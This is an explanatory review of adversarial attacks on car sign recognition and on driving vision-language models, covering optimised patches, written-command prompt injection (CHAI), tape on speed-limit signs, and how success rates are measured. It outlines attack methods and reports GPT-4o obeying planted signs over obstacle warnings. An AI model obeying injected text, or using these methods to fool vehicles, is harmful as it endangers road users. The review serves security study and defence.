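Ma and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without the detection loss, the stop-sign pattern worked in 0.9% of simulated scenes. Without the CLIP loss, it worked in 88.6%, but the word "STOP" often reappeared in the picture.

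### How well the false signs worked on detectors and people

For the physical tests, the team filmed printed patterns outdoors from up to 30 metres away, at several angles and in sun, cloud and darkness. The false sign registered in 83.3% of frames on average across the two patterns. The pattern for a 5 km/h limit worked in 96.6% to 98.8% of frames in all three kinds of light, while the stop-sign pattern worked in 85.4% in sun, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night.

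The main physical tests used YOLO v5, the same detector that guided the design, although the abstract attributes the 83.3% to transfer. Separate tests do show good transfer. The stop-sign pattern fooled six other detectors in 64% to 100% of frames when seen head-on on a sunny day. In a simulated comparison across eight detectors, DiffSign averaged 82.7%, compared with 17.0% for the older pattern by Zhao and colleagues. The older pattern scored 98.6% on YOLO v3, the detector it was designed for, but no more than 20.4% on any other.

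The team then showed pictures to 121 people and asked whether they contained a real sign of the given type. For DiffSign, 21% said yes, compared with 90% for genuine signs. The pattern by Zhao and colleagues also got 21%, so DiffSign is no better at avoiding being taken for a sign. It does look more ordinary, as 41% thought its pictures were likely to appear in daily life, against 12% for the older pattern. Most people still did not think so, although they were judging pictures rather than glancing at a roadside while driving.

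A further test with 100 people helps explain why the disguise works. When the team removed only the lettering from a stop sign, just 19% of people recognised it, but the detector still found a stop sign in 82% of images. Removing the octagonal shape cut the detector's rate to 62%. People appear to rely mainly on the word, while the detector relies more on shape and colour. The effective patterns can therefore keep much of the real sign's appearance, so they look less like arbitrary logos than the idea of a disguise suggests.

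None of the defences Ma and colleagues tried offers an easy fix. Simple filters such as JPEG compression and blurring helped only at high strength, and some attacks still succeeded. NutNet, which looks for suspicious patches, cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found just 4% of genuine signs. NAPGuard, another patch finder, preserved 97% of genuine detections but left the attack's success rate at 83%. ContraNet, which checks whether a picture's content fits its label, caught patterns without lettering but missed those with lettering, even where people might not be able to read it.

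The team suggests making detectors depend more on text. This seems sensible for stop signs, because an attacker would then have to add something close to the word "STOP", which people would be more likely to notice.

### From research detectors to cars

Jia and colleagues tested hiding and untargeted misclassification attacks on a new 2021 car that recognised only speed limits. The car normally displayed a limit after passing the sign, but it did not show "40" for either altered 40 km/h sign. They did not name the car or say how many runs they made, and they report no appearing attack on it.

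That success mostly did not carry over to other cars. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the hiding attacks by Eykholt, Zhao, Jia and their respective colleagues and tried them on four cars from 2023 and 2024. Of 30 combinations of attack, surrogate model, sign and car, 28 failed in all three runs. The attack by Jia and colleagues failed on every car, while the other two each hid a stop sign, both from the same car. The rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals, or better, on research detectors, so poor copying probably doesn't explain the failures.

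DiffSign has stronger evidence from cars, though it is still thin. Ma and colleagues tested two production cars from unnamed leading brands. They showed one car a pattern for a 5 km/h limit and the other a pattern for a "children crossing" warning. The tests took place on a sunny afternoon, with the pattern either straight ahead or off to the side, and the car made ten passes in each scenario. Between passes, the team moved the car away to clear its memory of the sign. A pass counted as a success if an experimenter in the back seat saw the false sign on the car's displays.

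The overall success rate was 97%. The paper doesn't give the number of scenarios, but the figure must rest on a few dozen passes, since 29 successes out of 30 would be 96.7% and 39 out of 40 would be 97.5%. This is good evidence that the patterns can fool those two systems in daylight. It is little evidence about other makes, and none about night driving, where the stop-sign pattern was weakest on the research detector. The team also didn't show a production car braking. Its 100% rate for unnecessary stops comes from ten simulator runs.

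Wang and colleagues tried to hide signs, while DiffSign makes them appear, and the two sets of car tests used different cars, so the results do not show that DiffSign is the better attack. Ma and colleagues write that they do not understand why their patterns transfer so well.

Newer hiding attacks also rely on research models. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed one patch against two detectors at once, adjusting the weight of each during the search. Across three detectors, the patch cut a standard accuracy measure to 28%, compared with 54% for a plain grey patch and 32% for the best earlier attack. They tested printed patches on people and vehicles, so the result shows progress in transferring attacks between detectors, but not that a car would miss a sign.

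### What each goal demands of the attacker

To hide a sign, an attacker has to reach it and leave an alteration that a road worker can find. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SwitchPatch*, tried to reduce the risk of discovery with a patch that leaves the sign readable until a trigger appears, such as coloured light or a nearby traffic cone. They tested it on research models and a small unmanned vehicle. The attacker still has to reach the sign and must also arrange the trigger.

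An appearing attack does not alter real signs. Ma and colleagues mention billboards, the backs of vehicles and clothing as places for a pattern, and removing a pattern from one place would not stop someone from using it in another. Their car tests cover only patterns that a car drove past, so a false sign on a moving lorry or a pedestrian's shirt remains an untested proposal.

Jia and colleagues argue that hiding a real sign is easier than making a false one appear, because a hiding pattern only has to erase the sign's features, while an appearing pattern has to imitate them well enough to survive printing and filming. Their transfer results fit this explanation. On four other detectors, hiding worked in 71% to 98% of frames and appearing in 12% to 55%.

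The order can reverse depending on the detector. When Zhao and colleagues ran their outdoor videos through Mask R-CNN, hiding attacks succeeded in 9% of frames and appearing attacks in 56.2%, which they attributed to the detector's sensitivity to stop signs. Carmakers face the same trade-off, since a system tuned to miss fewer real signs may accept more false ones.

Appearing attacks also have an advantage in cars that remember signs. Wang and colleagues point out that hiding a sign has to work at every moment when the system could detect it, while a false sign needs to register only once. An appearing pattern that works in 60% of frames could therefore be more of a threat than a hiding pattern that works in 96%.

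## Signs and patches aimed at driving models that read language

Ma and colleagues suggested making sign detectors depend more on lettering. Some newer driving models already read text on traffic signs and elsewhere, such as on a shop front or a handheld placard, so an attacker can show them written messages in plain language.

### How words on a sign reach the driving decision

A vision-language model takes in pictures and text together and produces text. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write its output as:

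y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))

Here f_t converts the prompt p, which holds the developer's instructions, into lists of numbers. f_v converts the image I into numbers of the same kind, and the language model f_l uses both to generate the answer y. In a driving system, the prompt might include the question "What should the car do next?", and the answer might be "brake". The research system DriveLM, for example, takes six camera images and answers a chain of questions about the scene before selecting an action.

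A plain sign classifier cannot take instructions from text on a sign. LISA-CNN, for example, can only return one of its 17 sign types, whatever someone writes on a placard. In a vision-language model, an order in the photograph reaches f_l in the same form as the developer's prompt, and nothing in the formula marks which one is the instruction. Security researchers call attacks that exploit this "indirect prompt injection". According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), they had previously treated prompt injection as a purely digital problem.

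An attacker can use either a patch or a readable sign. A patch can change f_v(I) so that the model describes a stop sign where there is none, which makes it an appearing attack on a new kind of model. With a readable sign, the model recognizes both the scene and the words correctly, but the words change its decision. Better perception should therefore help against patches but may make readable signs more effective. Burbano and colleagues had more success against GPT-4o than against a smaller model, which they attribute to GPT-4o's better text recognition.

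### A stop sign that exists only in the description

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) designed the patches in *PhysPatch* without access to the models under attack. They used three public image encoders from the CLIP family as surrogates, each of which turns a picture into numbers that represent its content. They had GPT-4o draw a picture of the false object, then adjusted a patch in a street photograph to bring the encoders' numbers for the photograph closer to those for the drawing.

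The main part of the loss, added up over the encoders, is:

1 − cos(g_adv, g_tar)

The vectors g_adv and g_tar summarise the altered photograph and the drawing. The loss is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. A second part compares smaller regions of the two pictures, after singular value decomposition reduces their features to the ten strongest components. The calculation does not use the target model's answer, so the attack works only if the patch also produces "stop sign" features in the target's own encoder.

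The team tested 12 general-purpose models on 992 photographs from nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes. It asked each model to describe the object most likely to affect the car's next driving decision. With patches covering about 1% of the image, the false stop sign appeared in 40.3% of GPT-4o's descriptions, 26.1% of GPT-4.1's and 14.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's. The better of two older patch methods reached 1.9% on GPT-4o. When the team asked for a driving action instead, GPT-4o acted on the false sign in 37.4% of cases, so a model that reports the sign apparently tends to act on it too. On a set of 100 photographs, a false speed-limit sign worked on GPT-4o 35% of the time.

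These figures come from digital images. The team also printed patches for ten real scenes and photographed them. The printed patches worked on Llama 3.2 in three scenes (compared with five for the digital versions of the same scenes), on GPT-4o in two (five), on Gemini 2.5 Flash in two (three) and on Claude Sonnet 4 in one (two). Ten scenes are enough to show that a printed patch can work, but too few to estimate reliably how often.

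Each patch was also tailored to one photograph. Guo and colleagues simulated changes of view for the printed patches but did not test them on an approaching vehicle. In a drone-landing task with readable signs, Burbano and colleagues found that signs designed for a single image worked on it 84% of the time but on only 48% of new images. Signs designed for many images at once kept a success rate of about 71%.

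The attacks targeted chat models answering questions about street photographs, although the paper's title refers to autonomous driving systems. The team left out two driving models, DriveLM and Dolphins, saying they work only in narrow settings.

### Patches against three driving models in a simulator

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested three models built for driving: Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. In the CARLA driving simulator, they put patches where a driver would expect advertising and did not intend them to create false traffic signs. In one scenario, a patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the model overlook a pedestrian on a crossing and recommend accelerating. In the other, a patch on a motorway billboard was meant to make it recommend turning right, towards a concrete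 barrier.

The search needed only the models' answers. In each of 150 rounds, the software generated 20 random patterns of changes and tested the patch once with each pattern added and once with it subtracted. It measured how far each answer was in meaning from a sentence the team wanted the model to produce. If adding a pattern gave a distance of 0.40 and subtracting it gave 0.46, the software favoured adding it. It then combined the 20 comparisons to adjust the patch slightly. By the team's count, this took about 6,000 queries per patch.

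| Model | Unsafe advice without a patch | With a patch, crossing | With a patch, motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 73.1% | 79.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 71.8% | 75.6% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 68.4% | 81.7% |

These rates are shares of frames, and the overall ones, from 73.5% to 76.0%, are too close to rank the three designs. The longest unbroken run of unsafe advice averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames, taken half a second apart, so a majority vote over a few frames would not have removed it.

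The patch sometimes produced unsafe advice without removing the pedestrian from LeapVAD's description. The descriptions still contained a word such as "pedestrian" or "crossing" in 48.2% of the frames with a patch, and the advice was unsafe in 68.4%, so at least 16.6% of these frames had both. Some of these descriptions may have said that there were no pedestrians, because the team only searched for keywords. Even so, the overlap suggests that checking whether a model has detected a hazard isn't enough to ensure that its advice is safe.

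The study has two gaps besides the lack of a physical test. It reports no comparison with an ordinary advertisement in the same place, so it doesn't separate the effect of the optimised pattern from that of any large, bright poster. It also names only Dolphins in describing the search queries, so it is unclear whether the patches tested on the other two models were optimised for each of them or transferred from Dolphins.

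### Signs that anyone can read

Burbano and colleagues' attack, CHAI, puts a short written command, rather than a hidden pattern, where the camera will see it. A language model first proposes phrases, tests them on the target model and uses the failures to revise them. A second search then combines the best phrases with different colours to find the sign that produces the attacker's chosen answer in as many images as possible. The attack is black-box, but the attacker has to query the model repeatedly and know its system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer.

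The team digitally added the sign to nuScenes photographs and tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model with public weights, on DriveLM's questions. It also printed signs and placed them in front of a small robot car in a university building. Another robot blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. The table gives the share of cases in which the model chose the attacker's action.

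| Test | Model | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| New street photographs | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| New street photographs | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign to one side | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robot car, sign to one side | InternVL | 17.4% | 42.1% |

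The signs have a large effect on GPT-4o. Their effect on InternVL in street photographs is much weaker than the 51.3% figure suggests, because the model chose the attacker's action a third of the time with no sign. UC Santa Cruz reports "81.8% success on driverless cars" as its headline result, but that figure comes from the street photographs.

Burbano and colleagues describe their results on new photographs as "transferability", but they tested the sign on the same model they had designed it for. Transfer usually means that an attack works on a different model. A readable command might well work on other models, since they all learn to read, but the study doesn't test this.

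In one robot test, GPT-4o's output included a description of the sign and a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but still instructed the car to move forward because the sign suggested this was safe. In another example, the model followed the attacker's sign instead of a real stop sign that was also in view. Commands in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so an attacker could make a sign less obvious to passers-by by using a language they don't know.

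Like a sign classifier, GPT-4o responded to the sign's appearance, not only its wording. When the attacker wanted DriveLM to drive on, GPT-4o obeyed plainly coloured signs 66% of the time and signs with optimised colours 84% of the time.

### When obeying a sign is an error

Drivers also take instructions from written notices, so a driving model isn't wrong simply because it acts on written words. For example, a board at roadworks may tell drivers to cross a line they would normally respect and use the oncoming lane. A car that ignored the board might drive into a trench.

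Obeying a notice is not an error just because no authority put it up. A driver should heed a resident's cardboard warning about a hole in the road, even though it has no official standing. An official diversion sign may be wrong because a crew forgot to remove it. Drivers can rarely check who put up a notice, and Burbano and colleagues make the same point about machines. They argue that authentication works for a smart speaker that takes commands from only one household, but a public street has no fixed list of people whose instructions count.

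A better test is what a careful driver would do on seeing the same notice in the same scene. No careful driver would obey a placard by moving off into people on a crossing, so a model that does is wrong. A convincing forged diversion on an empty road would fool the driver too, so the fault there lies with the forger. The colour results also point to a real error, because if changing only the colours of a readable sign changes the model's decision in an otherwise identical scene, at least one of the two decisions must be wrong.

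Burbano and colleagues conclude that the system has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its physical state, surroundings and task. This is hard to build into a car, and GPT-4o failed at it even after identifying the risk of a collision. Filtering all text out of the image would stop the attack, but the car could not read the roadworks board either. Torque News lists reading temporary construction signs among the abilities of Li Auto's MindVLA driving model, so a filter would remove part of the reason for using such a model.

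A more limited safeguard would let written words make the car more cautious but never let them cancel braking for a person or an obstacle. That would block the most dangerous commands in the CHAI tests and still allow the car to follow a diversion. It would not keep the car from obeying a false order to stop, which could be dangerous on a fast road.

### Cars on sale in late 2026

At least two Chinese carmakers, Li Auto and XPENG, sell cars with vision-language-action models, which output driving actions alongside or instead of text. Li Auto released its first such model in August 2025, according to 42how's *How Is LI Auto Revolutionizing EV Safety with VLA and AES?* (2025). On 10 September 2026, it began sending a newer model, Mach VLA 2.0, to cars already on the road. The update covers nearly a million owners, according to 第一财经's *理想汽车李想：马赫VLA 2.0开始陆续推送至已交付AD Max车型* (2026).

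XPENG began the full rollout of its second-generation model on 22 September, along with a smaller version for less powerful computers (Aya, 2026, *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup*). At the end of November, it announced a way to run the model on an older chip (Sia, 2026, *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips*). XPENG (2026) describes the model as a supervised system, so it is still driver assistance.

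A driving model with "language" in its name doesn't necessarily make decisions by writing sentences. XPENG says its new model goes directly from vision to action, without the step in which earlier designs turned the scene into words. The CHAI tests attacked models that answer in words, so their success rates can't simply be applied to this design. However, Gasgoo's *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March* reports that the model still combines linguistic data with vision and motion. A sign's lettering also remains visible to the camera.

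Language may also reach the driving system through the driver's requests. XPENG has announced an additional model for its G9L that interprets a driver's vague requests and can send driving commands to the car, according to 新浪汽车's *何小鹏：G9L将搭载“VLA+VLM舱驾一体”功能* (2026). 42how's *LI Auto i8 Launches* describes how Li Auto's model also takes spoken requests, such as to drive more slowly or change lanes. These functions are designed to obey the driver, which isn't evidence that either car would obey a stranger's placard.

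None of the three attack studies tested a car on sale or tried to transfer a sign or patch to a carmaker's own model.

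## Altered speed-limit signs tested on production cars

Most tests of altered signs on production cars have used speed-limit signs. At the time of the first tests, most systems on sale recognised only those signs. Two teams, one at the car-electronics company Harman and one at the security company McAfee, tried the laboratory methods of 2017 and 2018 on real cars. Harman's team continued to use optimised patterns, but McAfee's eventually used a strip of tape instead.

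### Harman's grey patterns

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) tried to fool a car's sign recognition without access to its software. They describe the result as the first successful physical attack of this kind on a commercial system. They started from DARTS, which calculates a pattern on a thumbnail of the sign and enlarges it for printing, and made three changes.

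DARTS simulates a set of views chosen before the search begins, whereas the Harman team generated new random views at every step. With 32 views per step, a 3,000-step search covers 96,000 views, while each step stays quick to compute. The team also simulated daylight changes more realistically, by scaling the picture's brightness rather than adding the same amount to every pixel.

The third change made the pattern harder to notice. The usual size penalty is a poor guide to what people see. A small red dot on a white sign can get a lower penalty than a pale grey one, although a driver would notice the red dot first. The team therefore added a penalty for colour:

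L = (‖ε_R − ε_G‖ + ‖ε_R − ε_B‖) / 2HW

Here ε_R, ε_G and ε_B are the changes to the red, green and blue values, and H and W are the height and width of the image. The differences and the penalty are zero if the pattern darkens all three colours of a pixel by the same amount, but the penalty rises if it darkens only green and blue, which turns the pixel reddish. The team weighted this term heavily enough to practically rule out colour. The team thought people might mistake the smooth grey blotches on the finished signs for wear or sun damage, but didn't test this on drivers.

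### From 1,500 candidates to a few dozen

The team designed its patterns on two classifiers that it had trained on speed-limit signs from the German benchmark. It expected fewer than 5% of the patterns to transfer to a car. Even between the two classifiers, nearly all the patterns designed on the one with 32 × 32 pixel input failed on the one with 128 × 128 pixel input, although patterns transferred well in the other direction.

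Printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been expensive, so the team first showed the candidates on a television and photographed the screen from various distances and angles. The car's own system worked only while the car was moving, so the team used a third classifier of a different design instead. Each candidate's score was the share of views in which this classifier misclassified the altered sign, counting only views in which it classified the clean version correctly.

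The team screened about 1,500 candidates this way. About 100 scored above 0.9, and a few dozen of those seemed to have a reasonable chance of working on the road. The team chose a final set to print from these, preferring high scores but including both faint and obvious patterns.

### Laps on a test track

The team put altered and clean signs around a test track in the Negev desert in Israel and drove an unnamed car past them for several laps. The team varied the car's speed from 30 to 70 km/h and its position in the lane, over several hours as the daylight changed. It recorded the readings that the sign recognition sent to the rest of the car over the CAN bus, the network that carries messages between a car's electronic units. The team reports no effect on the car's speed.

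About 40% of the printed signs caused misreadings, and those that did caused them on almost every lap. This is better evidence than the RP2 drive-by videos against the objection that a moving car would read altered signs correctly. Nobody cropped the images by hand, and the misreadings occurred despite whatever tracking or voting the production software used.

However, 40% is the success rate of the finalists, so the experiment can't show how often an unscreened pattern would fool the car. Suppose the team printed 20 signs and eight worked. Those eight would be about 0.5% of the 1,500 candidates, though some of the rejected patterns might have worked too. The 40% is also imprecise because the team tested so few signs. Eight successes out of 20 would fit a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 61%, and extra laps don't narrow that range because they test the same signs again.

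An attacker could also screen patterns, and needs only one that works. The television test narrows the choice, but more than half of the signs that passed it still failed on the track. To find out which ones work, the attacker would have to drive the same model of car past them.

### The one-minute freeze

The team expected the car to read an altered sign correctly, misread it as the chosen wrong limit, or not react. Some signs instead froze the car's sign recognition for about a minute. The team couldn't find the cause without access to the software. It compared the freeze to a denial-of-service attack, which disables a system instead of deceiving it, and counted the freeze as a successful attack. At 50 km/h, a car travels more than 800 metres in a minute and would presumably miss any other speed-limit signs on the way.

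Because the 40% includes freezes, the share of signs that the car read as the attacker's chosen limit must be lower. However, the Harman team counted no reaction as a failed attack, reasoning that ignoring a suspicious sign is a valid defence. Jia and colleagues, who tested a 2021 car, instead counted the absence of "40" on the display as a success. If the Harman team had scored its laps that way, its success rate could only have gone up.

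### McAfee's path from stickers to tape

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes 18 months of research that began by reproducing RP2. The team's first stickers made a webcam classifier read a stop sign as "added lane". The team then switched to speed-limit signs, because cars of the time didn't brake for stop signs but might pass a speed limit to the cruise control. In the laboratory, its stickers made the classifier read a 35 mph sign as 45 mph. The classifier still read signs correctly with stickers in random places, so the calculated positions mattered.

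The team then borrowed colleagues' cars, a Tesla Model S and a Model X from 2016. Both had a Mobileye camera system with the EyeQ3 chip. The stickers worked almost immediately, and the Model X displayed 85 for a 35 mph sign. The team then removed the stickers step by step to see how many the attack needed. The misreading continued even when only one strip of black electrical tape was left, on the first digit.

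McAfee presents its car tests as evidence that attacks designed on open models transfer to closed ones. The tape weakens that interpretation, because a mark that made a 3 look more like an 8 was enough to fool the car's camera, whereas fooling the laboratory classifier took four stickers in particular places. The original stickers may have fooled the car for the same reason as the tape, in which case the calculations on the laboratory model contributed little. Harman's blotches, which the search spread over large areas of the sign, are stronger evidence of transfer.

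### From the misread sign to the accelerator

The McAfee team then used an owners' forum and Tesla's release notes to find a link between the camera and the speed control. Speed Assist, which Tesla had introduced in 2014, tracked the current limit. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and keeps its distance from the car ahead, could adopt that limit as its set speed. For this to happen, the driver had to double-tap the cruise control lever after the camera misread the sign.

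*Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla* (Stumpf, 2020) describes the order of events in McAfee's demonstration. The car rolls slowly towards the sign, and "85" appears on the instrument display. The driver then switches on the cruise control, and the car accelerates towards 85 mph. The driver brakes at about 50 mph, so the car never reaches that speed.

The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020) reports from McAfee's test records that the team ran 125 tests on the Model X over four days, with various arrangements of stickers and tape. The camera read 85 in 25 of the 43 tests with the single strip (58%). McAfee told The Register that the camera did not always misread the sign while the car was moving, but that whenever it did, the cruise control adopted the wrong speed.

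The car sped up only after the driver double-tapped the lever, not whenever it passed a taped sign. A car already cruising at 35 mph would presumably have shown the wrong limit and kept its speed. The driver could also notice the displayed 85 mph limit before tapping, and could brake afterwards. Stumpf adds that the cruise control still responded to traffic, so the tape could not have made the car ignore a stationary vehicle ahead. The danger was greatest for a driver who tapped the lever out of habit on an empty road.

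### Newer cameras and untested cars

McAfee also tested a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera, and the altered signs did not appear to fool it. McAfee called this testing "very limited". The result is encouraging, but it can't show whether Mobileye had fixed the general weakness or the new camera only read those particular signs correctly.

The newest Teslas of the time had no Mobileye camera and, according to McAfee, did not appear to recognise traffic signs at all. Their immunity to the tape therefore doesn't show whether a newer sign-reading system would resist it. Tesla has since brought sign reading back, so the 2020 result doesn't apply to its current cars.

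Audi, Mazda and Nissan also used the EyeQ3, according to Stumpf, who found no sign that anyone had run the test on their cars. The Register says the EyeQ3 was in more than 40 million vehicles, but McAfee gives that number for Mobileye's camera system in general. A car from another make with the same chip might only have displayed the wrong limit, because Tesla's software provided the link to the cruise control.

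### Other tests on cars and add-on devices

Two further studies name the car, a Renault Captur, but the system attacked was a Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on camera and display that warns the driver and can't change the car's speed. In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) projected speed-limit signs from a drone, and the device displayed 90 km/h on a city road with a 30 km/h limit. The projections also looked like signs to people, so the attack was closer to forgery than to an appearing attack, which uses hidden patterns.

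The team also projected speed limits that don't exist. The device read 88 as 80, 71 as 70, 69 as 60 and both 180 and 190 as 110. It ignored others, including 27, 43 and 150. Changing the sign's colours made no difference, but the device detected none of the seven other shapes the team tried. It apparently accepted a rough match between the digits and a limit it could recognise, as long as the sign was round. The EyeQ3's reading of the taped 35 looks like the same kind of error, although the two products may have used different software.

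*bAdvertisement* (2022) tested the same device with a printed lottery advertisement on the back of a car in a closed car park. The device misread winning numbers in the advertisement as speed limits of 30 or 50 km/h. The researchers had changed a 35 to a 30 because the device didn't recognise 35 km/h signs, but the 50 was part of the original advertisement.

Later studies have not named their cars. Wang and colleagues included a 25 mph sign in their hiding tests but withheld the names of the four car models. Ma and colleagues hid the brands in their photographs while they reported the weakness to the manufacturers. Withholding the names protects owners, but other researchers can't repeat the tests on the same models or check whether an update has changed the result. McAfee's is still the only one of these tests in which a misread limit made a production car accelerate.

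### Whether the tape is an adversarial example

Intel, which owned Mobileye, argued that the tape was not an adversarial attack, since it might have fooled some human drivers too, according to Digital Trends. One could also object that putting tape on a digit requires no neural network or calculation.

An alteration made without calculation can still count as adversarial, because Morgulis and colleagues define an adversarial image by its effect on the classifier, regardless of how someone found the alteration. The lottery advertisement also needed no optimisation, but the device detected a speed limit where people saw an advertisement.

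Intel's objection is more serious. Ma and colleagues count something as an attack only if people and the machine read it differently, so a genuine stop sign is not an attack on a stop-sign detector. If most drivers read the taped sign as 85, as the camera did, the tape turned one sign into another and was not an attack by this definition.

If someone gradually paints the 3 on a 35 sign into an 8, people and the camera both read 35 at first and 85 at the end, when the sign is a forgery. Somewhere in between, the camera may already read 85 while most people still read 35, and only then is the sign an adversarial example. McAfee reports that many people who saw the taped sign did not realise anyone had altered it, which suggests that they read it as 35. The camera read 85 in only 58% of the tests, so the mark was probably close to the point where the camera's reading changed.

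On this evidence the tape probably meets the definition, but the evidence about how people read the sign is weak. McAfee does not say how many people viewed it, and people looking at a sign in a test have more time than drivers passing it. Showing the sign briefly to a group of drivers and asking them the limit would answer the question better than arguing over the definition.

Drivers also judge whether a limit makes sense. Jalopnik's *Test Confirms A Tesla Can Be Fooled Into Speeding* points out that nearly all drivers would suspect a mistake if they saw an 85 mph sign on a busy city street, even a genuine one. The Tesla's cruise control accepted the 85 mph limit once the driver had double-tapped the lever. A classifier that can tell a taped 3 from an 8 would prevent this misreading, but it would still accept a well-made forgery. To reject a forgery, the car needs to check whether the limit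 is plausible for the type of road.

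## When a fooled camera image becomes a fooled car

In McAfee's tests, every misreading of the taped sign reached the Tesla's cruise control. Most studies of altered signs go only as far as the camera image and report frame-level success, the share of single images in which the attack changes the model's output. The safety of the people in the car depends on system-level success, which is whether the attack makes the car as a whole show or do the wrong thing when it matters.

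Frame-level and system-level success rates can't be calculated from each other. Suppose a car registers a sign after detecting it briefly. If stickers hide a stop sign in every image from the far half of an approach and in none from the near half, frame-level success is 50%, but the car registers the sign in the near half every time, so system-level success is 0%. If a false sign fools the detector throughout the far half and never in the near half, frame-level success is also 50%, but the car registers the false sign on every approach, so system-level success is 100%.

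### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang and colleagues measured the system-level success of three published hiding attacks on four production cars, and 28 of 30 combinations failed in all three runs. The team designed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and tried the resulting six patterns on five pairings of a car with a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. There were five pairings because one car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both.

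Attacks were scored by what a driver would see. An attack on a stop sign counted as successful if the car had not displayed the sign by the time it drove past. An attack on a speed limit sign counted as successful if the limit did not appear as the car passed the sign, because these cars show a new limit only when they are halfway past it.

The cars displayed the unaltered signs on every run. On every run, the two combinations that worked hid the stop sign from the car that recognised both kinds of sign. The attacks succeeded in 6.67% of runs, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the original papers counted images on research detectors and Wang and colleagues counted drives. The attack by Jia and colleagues had the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, but never worked on the cars. One of the two patterns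 that did work came from the attack by Eykholt and colleagues, which had the lowest reported rate, 18.9%.

The tests took place on sunny afternoons in a rooftop car park, at its speed limit of 5 mph. At that speed a car takes more than 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres, compared with about two seconds at 35 mph, so it has longer to get a clear view of the sign. This makes the sign harder to hide than on an ordinary road, so 6.67% may be too low for normal traffic. There were also only three runs, and an attack that works 60% of the time would still fail all three in about 6% of cases. Maps can't explain the failures, because no map would include a sign newly placed in the car park.

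### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars kept detected signs in memory. To check, they parked each car, displayed an unaltered sign by the roadside for one or three seconds and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past the empty spot.

Three of the four cars behaved every time as if the sign were still there. The display either showed a speed limit as the car passed the place where the sign had been, or kept showing a stop sign until the car reached that place. This is spatial memorisation, since ordinary tracking would have dropped the sign within seconds. The team waited at most sixty seconds, so the cars may retain signs for longer than that.

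Wang and colleagues suggest that this memory may be a major reason the published attacks did so badly, because a hiding attack has to work throughout the approach to fool such a car. Their own results for individual cars make that doubtful. None of the six patterns fooled the one car without this memory, while the car that two patterns did fool kept stop signs in memory for the full minute. The scoring may explain part of this, since even a brief appearance of the stop sign on the display would count as a failed attack. But memory makes a difference only when a pattern works part of the time, and the simplest explanation for most of the failures is that the patterns didn't transfer to those cars' networks at all.

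### Two system-level measures

For those patterns, Wang and colleagues worked out how frame-level rates should translate into system-level rates. Suppose a car can detect a sign from distance d, travels at speed v and must see the sign for time t to memorise it. The car covers a distance of vt in that time, so its approach contains m = d/(vt) segments, each giving it one chance to memorise the sign. A car that detects signs from 50 metres, travels at 10 metres per second and needs one second to memorise a sign has five chances.

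Let x be the probability that the attack works in any one segment. A hiding attack has to work in all of them:

hiding success = x^m

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment, which has a probability of (1 − x)^m, so:

appearing success = 1 − (1 − x)^m

With m = 5, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time in each segment succeeds on 0.9⁵, or 59%, of approaches. An appearing attack that works only 10% of the time in each segment succeeds on 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The gap between the two is widest at x = 0.5, where hiding succeeds on 3.1% of approaches and appearing on 96.9%. For the same x, hiding is never easier than appearing, because an attack that works in every segment also works in at least one.

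Real attacks work better at some distances than at others, so the full measure multiplies the success rates from separate distance bands, each raised to the power m/n, where n is the number of bands. The team used it to re-score the three hiding attacks on printed stop signs, against both the detectors the attacks were designed for and six others.

| Hiding attack | Detector | Frame-level success | System-level estimate |
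|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | YOLO v2 (white-box) | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | YOLO v3 (white-box) | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLO v5 (white-box) | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| Eykholt and colleagues | Six others (transfer) | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Six others (transfer) | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | Six others (transfer) | 35.7% | 11.0% |

On the detector it was designed for, the appearing attack by Zhao and colleagues had only about a third of the frame-level success of their hiding attack, but its system-level estimate was 87.6%. On the six other detectors, the estimate was 64.2%. Some improvements also look unnecessary when judged at the system level. Nesting one pattern inside another, which Zhao and colleagues introduced to extend the range, raised the frame-level success of an appearing attack by 22 percentage points but its system-level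 estimate only from 98.2% to 100%.

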